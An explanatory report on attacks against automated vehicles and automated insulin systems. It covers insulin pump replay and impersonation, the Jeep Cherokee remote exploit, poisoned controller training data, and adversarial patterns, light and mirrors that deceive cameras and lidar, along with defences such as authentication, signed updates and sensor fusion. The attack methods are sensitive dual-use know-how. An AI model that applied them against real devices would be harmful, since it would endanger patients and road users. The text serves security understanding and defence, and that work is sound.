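# Protecting AI-Controlled Vehicles and Drug-Dosing Devices from Attackers

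## How automated vehicles and insulin systems turn measurements into action

Automated vehicles and automated insulin systems both take measurements, compute a response in software, and carry it out on a road or in a body without waiting for a person to approve it. They then measure again to see what the action did. Engineers call this repeating cycle a control loop. The software that computes the response is the controller, and the part that moves something, such as a brake, a steering motor or a pump motor, is the actuator.

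Automated vehicles and insulin systems are both in everyday use. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The American Diabetes Association lists automated insulin delivery (AID) as a preferred treatment for eligible children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes (Jia and Liu, *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents*, 2026).

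Feedback lets a control loop correct small errors. If a car drifts to the left, the next measurement shows the drift and the controller steers back. But this only works while the measurements are accurate. If an attacker keeps falsifying them, the controller keeps correcting an error that does not exist, and each correction pushes the real car, or the real glucose level, further from where it should be. Security researchers use the term "false data injection" for replacing or altering measurements on their way to the controller.

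### The driving loop

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, says its cars carry three main kinds of sensor. Cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust that block a camera's view. The cars also use a stored high-definition map, which helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Waymo argues from its mileage that cameras alone are not enough for driverless operation at scale, though it has a commercial stake in that argument. The overlap between sensors matters for security because a false object that appears only to the cameras is still checked against lidar and radar data.

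The next steps are perception (what is out there), prediction (what it will do) and planning (where the car should go). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an architecture in which neural networks do all three. One network, the sensor fusion encoder, merges camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects and their properties. A second, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear. The car has room to drive past, but the vision-language model's output gives it a reason to turn round. A third component uses both networks' outputs to predict how other road users will behave and to generate candidate trajectories, which are paths with timing. A control step then turns the chosen trajectory into a steering angle and a braking or driving force.

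Waymo concedes that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning on their own, so the fusion network handles anything urgent. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov says "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. The networks on the car are also compressed versions of larger ones that would run too slowly on board.

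Waymo puts a separate validation layer between planning and control to check every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This layer is a runtime monitor, a component that can block or replace commands during operation. Waymo describes it as AI-based, so it does not rely only on fixed rules.

Other companies differ more in their sensors and degree of human supervision than in their type of AI. Understanding AI finds that Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems in much the same terms. Supervision is the bigger difference for safety. A driver-assistance system (Level 2 in the industry's scale) steers and brakes while a person watches the road and remains responsible. A driverless system (Level 4) does all the driving within a defined area or set of conditions, and must reach a safe state, such as a controlled stop, without help from anyone in the car.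 Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into a driverless system "a false summit", which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads as aimed at Tesla. If an attacker deceives the car, a supervising driver who is paying attention and has time to act might correct it, but a robotaxi has no such driver.

### The insulin loop

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets tissue absorb glucose from the blood, so the person has to supply it. Dosing leaves little margin for error. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) notes that too much insulin can kill in hours and too little in days. An automated insulin delivery (AID) system handles much of the dosing with a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a controller and an insulin pump. The controller may run inside the pump or on a phone.

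The cycle starts when the CGM, a sensor under the skin, sends a reading, typically every one to five minutes. The sensor measures the fluid between cells and not the blood itself, so its readings trail behind whenever glucose changes quickly, after a meal for instance. The controller then estimates how much earlier insulin is still active, a quantity that clinicians call insulin on board. Only after that does it calculate a dose. The arithmetic resembles what people with diabetes do by hand:

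dose = (G − T) / S − IOB

An automated insulin system can calculate a correction dose by dividing the gap between measured and target glucose by the amount one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose, then subtracting the insulin on board, which is insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. If glucose is 90 mg/dL above target and one unit lowers it by 45, the person needs two units. If 1.5 units are still on board, the controller should add only half a unit. If it ignored insulin on board, it would order the full two units again at the next reading and at the one after. The stored record of past doses is therefore as critical to safety as the glucose reading, and an attacker has as much reason to falsify it.

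Commercial controllers elaborate on this in a few ways. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control sets the rate from the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed of change:

u(t) = K₁e(t) + K₂∫e(t)dt + K₃ de(t)/dt

where e is the gap between measured and target glucose and the three constants set how strongly each term counts. PID can respond only once glucose has already moved. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the person's metabolism to forecast glucose and picks the insulin that keeps the forecast nearest to target, which works as long as the model fits the person. Fuzzy logic encodes clinicians' rules of thumb. In a randomised crossover trial that Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, describe, participants spent 74.4% of the time in the target glucose range with personalised predictive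 control and 63.7% with PID.

Finally, the pump carries out the command. In GlucOS, a research system that limits what a learned model can order, each command sets the delivery rate for 30 minutes, though the software recalculates it every five minutes. If no new command arrives, the pump can keep following one based on an old reading.

### Do insulin systems use neural networks?

Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no AID system then used deep neural networks, because nobody could readily inspect the reasons for a dose and a bad prediction could be lethal. That still seems to be true of products on the market in late 2026. Jia and Liu's November 2026 table of commercial systems lists predictive control for Tandem's Control-IQ, Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX, a PID-derived method for the older MiniMed 670G and 770G, and an adaptive algorithm for the iLet. None is listed as a neural network,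 but the table covers only some systems, and labels such as "adaptive" are too vague to show much about the mathematics. Some marketed controllers do learn in a looser sense. The MiniMed 780G, for example, updates its settings for the individual user every midnight.

This could change soon, as neural-network systems are now in phase 3 trials, according to Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a podcast for clinicians. One published example is AIDANET, which six adults tried for a week each. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes it as an 11-kilobyte network that replaces a predictive controller of about 3,500 kilobytes. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small automatic doses came within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. This is reassuring for ordinary data, but it doesn't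 show how the network would behave on inputs an attacker chose because the two algorithms might disagree on them.

Insulin systems on the market have become more automated, but most are still hybrid closed-loop systems, which adjust background insulin themselves and rely on the user to announce meals. With the iLet, the user only enters whether a meal is small, medium or large, according to the US regulator, the FDA. Isaacs reports a new consensus framework under which a fully closed-loop system must work without mandatory meal or activity announcements and limit time with glucose below 54 mg/dL to under 1%. MedTech Dive reports that the pump maker Insulet has a stricter standard, which would also remove the clinician's initial settings.

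On 8 January 2026, the Cambridge company CamDiab announced European approval of the first commercial fully closed-loop algorithm (Williams, 2026, *Approval granted for world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm*). The resulting feature, CamAPS Liberty, runs a more proactive version of the existing CamAPS algorithm, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*. CamDiab intends it for periodic use and is releasing it in stages (Global Biotech Insights). Some products, such as Diabeloop's DBLG2, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, are only partway to fully closed-loop control. DBLG2 corrects for an unannounced meal, but glucose control may be weaker than if the user had announced it (PMLive).

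Without meal announcements, the controller has to detect meals from sensor readings. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a neural-network detector, developed on simulated patients, that caught 83.3% of meals after an average of 25.9 minutes. About one detection in six was false. A controller that responds to a pattern in the readings as if it were a meal will do so even when the patient hasn't eaten, so full automation depends more on accurate sensor readings. Hybrid systems are not necessarily safer from attack, since a forged meal entry can make them dose incorrectly too. Niu and Lam (2025), in *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, conclude that hybrid and fully automated systems share the same core parts and similar weaknesses.

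### Adversarial inputs, and why an attack is not an accident

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a model give a wrong output. Let f be the model, x an ordinary input and y the correct output, so that f(x) = y. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with δ in Δ

where Δ is the set of changes within the attacker's reach. In much of the research on image recognition, Δ contains every change smaller than some bound, often one too slight for a person to notice. On a road it might contain whatever fits on a sign. For a controller whose output is a number, such as an insulin rate, any tiny difference would satisfy "not equal", so the useful condition is that the output moves far enough to do harm. Nothing in the definition requires a neural network. A plain PID controller will compute exactly the right dose for a false reading, and the dose will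 still be wrong for the person.

The contents of Δ come from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker need not touch the electronics. For example, Venugopalan and colleagues include an adversary who influences a person's glucose readings through the food that person is served.

Both machines also fail without an attacker. For insulin systems, Niu and Lam list noise, lost signals, poor calibration, pressure on the glucose sensor when the user sleeps on it, and failures where the pump's tube enters the skin. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California's motor vehicle regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars had entered construction zones, and that the company paused freeway rides in every market.

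Accidental failure rates are a poor guide to the danger from an attacker, who can search for the worst case. Suppose a recognition model fails on one road scene in ten million. A fleet might drive for a long time before meeting that scene, but an attacker who finds it and can reproduce it can cause the failure on every attempt. The same problem affects redundancy. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand readings, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million. That estimate no longer holds if an attacker can deceive both sensors at once, because the failures are then not independent.

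Good safety records are limited evidence of how these systems would perform under attack. In December 2025, Waymo reported a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Jia and Liu cite registry data in which hybrid closed-loop therapy lowered the risk of severe low blood glucose. Both results are strong reasons to want the technology, but they come from ordinary use, and an attacker tries to create conditions outside it.

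### Seconds on the road, hours in the body

At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 29 metres each second. If an obstacle appears, or seems to, the system may have one second to perceive it, plan and brake, and any check on a command has to finish within that time. An insulin controller has five minutes between readings, which leaves time for slower checks and sometimes for asking the user.

An insulin system cannot remove a dose once it has delivered it. According to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, rapid-acting insulin begins to work in 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. Venugopalan and colleagues allow up to six hours for full absorption, so at one reading every five minutes, a dose can remain partly active through 72 further readings. A controller that detects an overdose can stop adding insulin, but the person then has to raise their glucose by other means, usually by eating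 sugar. A car can at least brake after a bad steering command, if it has enough room to stop.

Switching off as a fallback is not always safe for either machine. A car that stops in a freeway lane obstructs the traffic behind it. Jia and Liu note that interrupted insulin delivery can lead to ketosis, a build-up of acids in the blood, so guidelines tell AID users to carry backup injection devices and learn to monitor ketones. An attacker may therefore only need to trigger the fallback at a bad moment, or repeatedly, to cause harm.

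### Where an attacker can enter the loop

Manufacturers already know about some of these vulnerabilities and have recalled insulin products over security concerns. Others exist only because a learned model now interprets the scene.

| Point in the loop | Vehicle | Insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| The world being measured | Signs, markings and objects on or near the road | Food, or interference at the sensor site |
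| Sensors | Misleading light or radio signals | A tampered glucose sensor |
| Link to the controller | The vehicle's internal network | The radio link from the CGM |
| Stored information | Maps and software settings | Dose history, meal entries and personal settings |
| Models and decision rules | Recognition, prediction and planning | Glucose prediction and dose calculation |
| Host computer | Onboard computer and its update channels | The phone or pump running the controller |
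| Commands to the actuator | Steering and braking messages | Pump commands and the software that sends them |
| Alerts to people | Warnings to a supervising driver | Alarms that an attacker triggers or silences |

An attacker who compromises one of these points does not necessarily cause harm. Researchers distinguish model-level success, such as making a camera network misread one image, from system-level success, where the whole car or insulin system behaves dangerously. Other sensors, the next measurement, the record of insulin on board or a runtime monitor may prevent the first from leading to the second. Venugopalan and colleagues defend against malicious prediction models and malicious pump software, but they assume that the glucose sensor, the pump hardware and the communications between devices are sound. Even if their results are correct, their defense may not protect against a forged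 glucose reading.

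## How attackers gain access to vehicles and insulin systems

An attacker usually has to get into a system to falsify a measurement or command, although putting a misleading object beside the road requires no access. The main ways in are short-range radio, internet and fleet services, software updates and suppliers, and the data engineers use to build a controller. Cryptography can partly protect all of these, but it protects against different attacks in each case.

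### What encryption, authentication and signatures prevent

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. That keeps a person's glucose readings private, but encryption alone doesn't reliably show who sent a message or whether somebody altered it on the way. Authentication does. In a common design, the sender and receiver share a secret key k, and the sender attaches a tag computed from the key, the message m and a counter n that rises with every message:

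t = MAC(k, n, m)

MAC stands for message authentication code. The receiver recomputes the tag and acts on the message only if the two tags match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. An attacker without the key cannot make a valid tag for a new message. The counter prevents replay attacks, in which an attacker records a genuine command, including its tag, and sends it again.

To protect software updates, the manufacturer signs each one with a private key that it keeps secret, and each device checks the signature with the matching public key. If every device instead held the same secret key, anyone who extracted it from one device could forge updates for all of them. A device rejects updates without a valid signature, but it will still install bad code that the manufacturer signed by mistake or that an attacker signed with a stolen key.

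### Short-range radio and the insulin-pump recalls

Many older insulin pumps took commands by radio from a remote control or exchanged data with a glucose meter. If a pump cannot verify that a signal comes from a genuine accessory, anyone in radio range with the right equipment can change the dose.

In *Hijacking an insulin pump*, Li, Raghunathan and Jha (2011) demonstrated laboratory attacks on a popular glucose monitoring and insulin delivery system then on the market. Using public information and off-the-shelf hardware, they eavesdropped on its radio link and then impersonated its devices to alter the therapy. Encryption would have prevented the eavesdropping, but preventing the impersonation, which was the greater danger, requires authentication. They proposed two defences. A rolling code changes with each use, so an attacker cannot reuse a recorded one. Sending the signal through the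 patient's body makes it harder for someone across the room to communicate with the devices.

In 2011, the security analyst Jay Radcliffe hacked his own insulin pump at a summer conference, and in October the software firm McAfee reported weaknesses in a Medtronic Paradigm pump, according to MD+DI's *Hackable Medtronic Insulin Pump Leads to Company Probe* (2011). "It would only take one person to do this to kill someone," Radcliffe told the Associated Press (2011), but he added that the aim was not to alarm patients. Niu and Lam cite early experiments in which a lethal dose was feasible from at least 20 metres away over unencrypted radio links.

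Jha thought the practical risk was low and far outweighed by the benefits of insulin systems. In Purdue University's *New firewall to safeguard against medical-device hacking*, Jha also noted that locking these devices too tightly could keep medical staff from accessing them in an emergency. The team's next project was a separate wearable monitor that tracked a device's radio traffic and could jam suspicious messages. It could protect a pump whose software nobody could change, but it was a prototype, and patients would have had to carry one more device.

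Medtronic issued its first notice seven years after the laboratory work. In May 2018 an outside researcher reported a replay weakness in the remote controllers for the company's older MiniMed pumps. The remote, which Medtronic (2018) compared to a key fob, let the user take a dose of insulin without touching the pump. Someone nearby could copy the radio signal and replay it later to deliver a dose the user had not requested. The attack worked only if the user had registered a remote and turned on remote dosing, which was off by default. The attacker also had to be nearby twice, first when the user took a dose and again to replay the signal. The pump alerted the user, who could suspend the dose, according to *Medtronic MiniMed MMT-500 and MMT-503 Remote Controllers* (2018), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. These conditions make the attack much harder, but the alert only protects a user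 who notices it in time.

A more serious problem followed on 27 June 2019, when the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that an unauthorised person nearby could connect to certain pumps and change their settings to deliver too much insulin or stop delivery. Medtronic could not fix the affected pumps with an update, so the FDA recommended that patients replace them. The American Hospital Association (2019) estimated that about 4,000 US patients were still using them. Medtronic's bulletin (2019) credited earlier work by Radcliffe and others alongside the latest researchers, so some of the research behind the recall had been public for about eight years. Some patients outside the United States had no newer Medtronic pump to switch to, so the company advised them to continue using their pumps and take precautions, such as keeping the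 serial number secret.

In September 2021, Medtronic told everyone it believed might still have a remote controller to stop using it and send it back. It had originally notified only users whose pumps were under warranty, and had told them to switch off remote dosing when they were not using it. MedTech Dive reports that the recall covered 31,310 devices. Nothing technical had changed since 2018, but Medtronic said in its *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE RECALL* that after further review it had decided the risks outweighed the benefits. The FDA had already put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, in November 2019.

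Newer systems mostly use Bluetooth. Niu and Lam warn that its low-energy version is open to replay attacks and to "man-in-the-middle" attacks, in which the attacker sits between two devices and alters their messages. A pump's exposure depends on how its manufacturer sets up Bluetooth and what protection it adds. *Hacking a wireless insulin pump in 4 steps* (Laskov, 2026) describes a team that examined one pump's encryption and tested whether its controller could recognise a genuine pump, but it gives no results.

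### Internet services and the Jeep Cherokee

A car's computers send one another messages over an internal network, and some of those messages operate the brakes or steering. In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that they could stop an engine and affect braking by injecting messages into that network. Critics replied that an attacker would need physical access to the car and could then just as easily cut a cable. The following year the same groups gained access to a car remotely, but they didn't publish the details or name the car.

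*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes an attack on an ordinary 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Valasek and Miller broke into the entertainment unit and from there affected the steering and brakes. Their first version worked only from close by, but they then found that they could reach the same weakness from anywhere in the United States through the car's mobile connection.

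Two missing protections made this possible. The exposed service did not require authentication, so a stranger could give it instructions. Part of the entertainment unit also accepted replacement software without checking for a signature. The attackers needed altered software to reach the driving controls, so a signature check might have limited them to nuisances such as changing the radio station.

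Valasek and Miller told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014, and in May 2015 they told the company that the service could be reached over the mobile network. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015, five days before *Wired* published the story. The fastest fix came from the mobile network provider. FCA US (2015), the carmaker's American arm, reported that the provider tested a block on 22 July and extended it nationwide the next day, and that owners did not need to do anything. The company also recalled about 1.4 million vehicles at the request of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

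Repairing the cars took much longer. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), the company had dealt with 537,305 of them, or 38%, by its first report in October 2015, and reached almost 99% in July 2017. Without the network block, several hundred thousand cars would have stayed open to long-range attack for months after the method became public. Valasek and Miller believed that an unpatched car was still open to an attacker nearby, but NHTSA later recorded that a further block had closed the short-range weaknesses on 27 July.

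### Software updates and suppliers

Control of the update channel is probably the most valuable access an attacker can get, because it lets them replace the software. They can then change how the controller makes every decision, switch off its alarms, and remain in place after a restart, whereas falsifying one message affects only one decision.

Signed updates stop outsiders from installing their own code, but a signature only shows where code came from. If an attacker adds malicious code to a supplier's software before the manufacturer signs the finished product, every device will accept it. Old versions with known flaws also have valid signatures, so devices need to block attempts to reinstall them.

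Suppliers can also pass on ordinary mistakes. Harman International had supplied the vulnerable Jeep unit for Dodge, Ram and Chrysler models too. NHTSA opened an inquiry partly to find out whether other Fiat Chrysler vehicles had similar units (NHTSA, *ODI RESUME*, 2016). The carmaker then added 7,810 Jeep Renegades to the recall. Its remaining models were safe from this flaw because their radios had no built-in mobile or short-range wireless connection.

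When an insulin system's controller runs on a phone, its safety depends partly on additional suppliers, including the makers of the phone's operating system and of whatever else the user installs. Niu and Lam list malware on the host device among the main threats to the controller.

Leaving out the update channel would close one route for attackers, but it would also remove the means of repair. Medtronic's recalled pumps had no such channel, so patients had to exchange the hardware, while Jeep owners could get a software fix. For a device that people will wear or drive for years, an update channel with strong signatures seems clearly better than none.

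### One nearby device or a whole fleet

The pump attacks and the Jeep attack differ most in how the cost grows with the number of victims. Let F be the cost of finding a flaw and working out how to use it, v the extra cost of attacking each victim, and n the number of victims. The average cost per victim is

F/n + v

With the Medtronic remotes, v stays high because the attacker has to be near each user twice. With cars that share the same software and a mobile connection, v can be close to zero, and F is small per vehicle when spread over a million vehicles. Valasek and Miller pointed out that an attack could also spread by itself, with one compromised car searching for others and infecting them.

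The critics' objection that an attacker could cut a cable instead partly applies to the attack on a single pump, since anyone close enough to attack the pump has other ways to hurt its wearer. But a false insulin dose might pass for an accident. The objection does not apply to an attack on a fleet, because an attacker in another city cannot cut the cables in a million vehicles.

A fleet operator's own services raise the same problem. If a company can send maps, instructions or software to all its cars, an intruder in that service may be able to do so too. Even an order to stop could be harmful if every car in a city obeyed it at once. Giving each vehicle its own key helps, because a key stolen from one car won't work on the others. Releasing updates in stages also helps. Central control also lets defenders respond faster, as the mobile provider's overnight block showed.

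AI is likely to reduce the effort needed to develop an attack. The Jeep attack took two specialists three years of research. In November 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reported on AI-led searches of the software inside internet-connected devices. This was not a demonstration on a car or an insulin pump, but both contain software of this general kind, so the methods would probably carry over to some degree. Manufacturers can run the same searches before release, which helps with new products but does little for an old pump that nobody can update.

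### Has anyone been hurt?

When they reported on these cases, none of the regulators or manufacturers had confirmed an injury from a deliberate attack. In June 2019, the FDA knew of no patient harm, and Medtronic had no confirmed reports of anyone misusing the recalled pumps. By the 2021 recall, Medtronic had received no reports of injuries linked to the remote controllers. NHTSA closed its Jeep inquiry in January 2016 without a confirmed case of hacking.

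The absence of known attacks is decent evidence against a large one, because dozens of cars losing their brakes on one day would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence against isolated attacks. People who take insulin sometimes have dangerously low glucose for ordinary reasons, so a patient or doctor would have little reason to suspect an attack. The exposed group was also small. Even if every attack had been discovered, finding none among 4,000 patients in a year would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about one in 1,300 patients per year.

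The Jeep reports show that reporting of suspected hacks depends heavily on people knowing what to look for. NHTSA examined 30 complaints and field reports from owners who suspected hacking or whose cars had behaved oddly, and 26 of them arrived after the magazine article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported engine stalls and one reported sudden acceleration, but none described the steering and braking effects the researchers had produced. The publicity probably generated some false alarms, but earlier incidents may also have gone unreported because nobody had thought of hacking as an explanation.

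These statements cover only specific products, as of dates no later than 2021, so they cannot rule out later attacks or attacks on other models.

### Poisoned data

An attacker can also make a controller unsafe before anyone installs it. Engineers sometimes design a controller directly from recordings of how a machine responds, without first working out the machine's equations. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) that someone who can rewrite those recordings can make the finished controller destabilise the machine. The attacker does not need to touch the machine or know its equations or the engineers' design method.

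A version with one variable shows why. Let x be the machine's distance from its target and u the command, and suppose that at each step

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k)

If the controller sets u = Kx, each step multiplies the error by a + bK. The error shrinks as long as this multiplier is between −1 and 1. Now suppose the attacker alters the recorded values of x so that they seem to come from a machine with a + δ in place of a. The engineers, trusting the data, choose K so that

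−1 < a + δ + bK < 1

The true multiplier, a + bK, therefore lies between −1 − δ and 1 − δ. Stable multipliers lie between −1 and 1, so if the shift is 2 or more in either direction, every controller that looks stable in the falsified data will make the real error grow. With a smaller shift, some controllers the engineers might choose would still work. Digge and colleagues prove the same result for systems with many variables.

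In a test of the attack on a simulated chemical reactor with 15 recorded time steps, the design software found a controller that appeared to stabilize the system but actually made the reactor's state diverge exponentially. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise.

It is unclear how much of this applies to cars or insulin pumps, because the proof covers linear systems whose sensors measure every relevant variable, and neither a human body nor city traffic fits that description well. Digge and colleagues say the altered data is difficult to detect because it is consistent with a machine that could exist. But in their simulation the false values grew exponentially and soon moved far from the true ones, so a simple check for physically implausible readings might have caught them. They suggest that more selective changes could be much smaller, and leave this to future work.

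Protection has to start with authenticating the recordings from the sensor to the archive and tightly limiting who can change them. Engineers can also test the controller on the real machine under safe conditions, or on a model built from separate data. Signing the finished controller would not help, because the manufacturer would sign it without knowing that the recordings had been altered.

Attackers have already broken into software that prepares medical training data. *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software* (Faisal, 2026) reports Amazon's account of AI agents that took full control of a university server in September 2026 through a previously unknown flaw. The server ran MONAI Label, which research teams use to label scans and train imaging models, and which requires no login by default. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News,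 2026) describes the people behind the agents as suspected China-linked hackers. MONAI Label does not dose insulin, but an intruder with full control of the server could have altered the data used to train models.

### An authenticated message can still be false

Good authentication would have stopped the radio impersonation and replay attacks on insulin pumps, but it doesn't stop an attacker who changes the measurement before the device sends it. Niu and Lam note that a tampered glucose sensor can report wrong values. Its messages have valid tags and fresh counters, but the controller still receives the wrong glucose level and may calculate a harmful dose from it. A car's camera can likewise send an authenticated image of a misleading sign. To detect either attack, the controller needs an independent check on the data, such as a second sensor or a limit on how fast glucose can plausibly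 change.

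## Deceiving a vehicle's sensors and recognition software

An attacker beside the road can deceive a car without breaking into its computers. Some attacks interfere with the signal reaching a sensor, for instance by shining light into a camera or firing laser pulses at a lidar, so that the sensor records something that isn't there. In other attacks, the attacker puts up a sign, sticker or pattern that the camera records accurately but the recognition software misreads.

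Sensor interference and printed patterns call for different defences. Interference often leaves traces that a sensor's maker can test for, such as pulses arriving at odd times. A printed pattern produces a normal image, so engineers have to check how the software interprets it. Interference also usually needs equipment aimed at a moving car, whereas a printed pattern keeps working after the attacker leaves and can affect every car that passes.

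### Cameras

High-dynamic-range cameras combine several exposures to capture bright and dark areas in one image. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight*, describes research from September 2026 in which rapidly pulsing light made such cameras produce dark, overexposed or distorted pictures. Sound can blur an image by disturbing the motion sensors that steady the camera, and electromagnetic interference can add coloured strips. *AD²* (2026) studies how driving models cope with these distortions, but it imitates the blur in software, so it doesn't show how easily someone could blur the camera of a moving car.

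Interference tends to spoil an image without giving the attacker much control over what the software sees. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers, rate acoustic attacks on cameras as only moderately precise. Printed patterns can give more control. The attacker uses a computer to search for a pattern δ that makes the following average as small as possible:

E[ s(T(x + δ)) ]

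Here x is the real sign, s is the model's confidence that it sees the sign, and T is a random change of distance, angle or lighting. The attacker averages over many views because the printed pattern can't change as the car approaches from far away. Zhang and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with patterns aimed at moving vehicles, but think it can be overcome.

A pattern that deceives the recognition model is easiest to find for an attacker who knows the model's internal parameters. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti argue in *Crash Course* (2024) that real attackers will rarely have them. They also doubt that transfer attacks work well, in which an attacker designs the pattern on a public model and hopes that it also deceives the one in the car. Later tests on commercial cars have mostly supported this doubt for attacks that hide real signs, but not for attacks that make the car detect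 false ones.

### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing reflections, so a false pulse that the sensor accepts as a reflection creates a point at a false distance. Enough of these points can create a phantom obstacle or hide a real one. According to Zhang and colleagues, attackers can inject only a limited number of points over a narrow angle, and newer lidars check the timing of pulses or encode them. Creating a phantom within five metres of a car that uses a modern lidar remains difficult.

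But the phantom may not have to be that close. Zhang and colleagues describe a false vehicle that appears farther away and seems to move, so the car's prediction software forecasts a collision and the planner brakes. They think existing techniques could achieve this, but their argument comes from tracing errors through a typical driving system, not from a road test.

Mirrors can deceive lidar without any electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors can redirect lidar beams to create phantom obstacles or conceal real objects. The study measured the effect in controlled physical experiments, found that it disrupted the open-source driving system Autoware, and used a simulator to test different versions of the attack safely. A mirror is a passive object, like a misleading sign, but it alters the sensor's measurement, so the distinction between signal interference and deceptive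 objects isn't always clear.

Many vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan against a stored map or earlier scans. The estimated position needs to be accurate because a car often has less than a metre between its side and the lane marking. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on this method against a robot travelling a long distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also works in cities and indoors, where earlier attempts had often failed because landmarks are plentiful.

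### Stereo depth and striped patterns

Two cameras side by side see the same object in slightly different places. Software converts that shift, called the disparity d, into a distance Z:

Z = fB / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. To find d, the software takes a small area of the left image and looks for the best match in the right one. This is difficult with a striped surface because one stripe looks much like the next. If the stripes repeat every s pixels, then d, d + s and d − s can all seem correct.

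Suppose fB is 300 and a car is 10 metres ahead, so the true shift is 30 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels and the software matches the wrong stripe, it may find a shift of 40 pixels and calculate a distance of 7.5 metres, which could make the vehicle brake needlessly. It may instead find a shift of 20 pixels and calculate 15 metres, which could make the vehicle brake too late.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi, with two universities in Japan, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The article reports that this weakness affects several sensors, conventional algorithms and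 AI models. Rampazzi says that regularly spaced objects with repeating patterns, such as fences, can cause the same error without an attacker.

Rampazzi's team also developed defences. They changed the software for conventional algorithms so that it recognises repetition and doesn't choose a wrong match, and they modified the models in AI-based systems. They tested their approach in simulation and with a real vehicle at the university's test facility. The university's announcement gives no success rates and doesn't name a commercial driving system, so it's hard to tell how many cars on the road have the problem.

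Stripes don't always cause an error. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeating pattern barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The paper concludes that a small patch needs a more elaborate design, but the Florida team says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on the pattern and the depth software, which seems likely.

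Other work on stereo depth has also tested only the distance estimate. For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a ground vehicle with cameras as high as a typical SUV's approached printed patches and stopped two metres away, recording about 144 image pairs per test. The researchers did not measure whether a car would have braked or crashed. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, also reported a result about depth models, which they deceived with a pattern covering an object's whole surface. Light beams can cause similar errors. *DoubleStar* (2021) shows how they make the software match glare from different sources and report a nearby obstacle that doesn't exist.

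### When combining sensors helps

A false stereo distance matters less if the car also has lidar and radar, but how much less depends on how the car's sensor fusion software combines the sensors' readings. Zhang and colleagues find that an error in one sensor reaches the planner only if it dominates the combined result. Many published attacks assume a car that relies on the attacked sensor alone, or gives it the most weight.

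Two simple rules for combining a camera and a lidar show the trade-off. Let a be an attacker's chance of deceiving the camera and b the chance of deceiving the lidar, and assume for now that the two events are independent.

| Rule for accepting an obstacle as real | Chance of inventing an obstacle | Chance of hiding an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report it | ab | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) |
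| Either sensor is enough | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | ab |

If an attacker has an independent 20% chance of fooling each of two sensors, requiring both to agree before the vehicle registers an obstacle cuts the chance of a phantom obstacle to 4% but raises the chance of a hidden one to 36%. Accepting either sensor's report reverses those figures. Real fusion software weighs evidence in subtler ways, but it can't avoid this trade-off entirely, so a designer who worries most about missed pedestrians will have to accept some braking for phantom obstacles.

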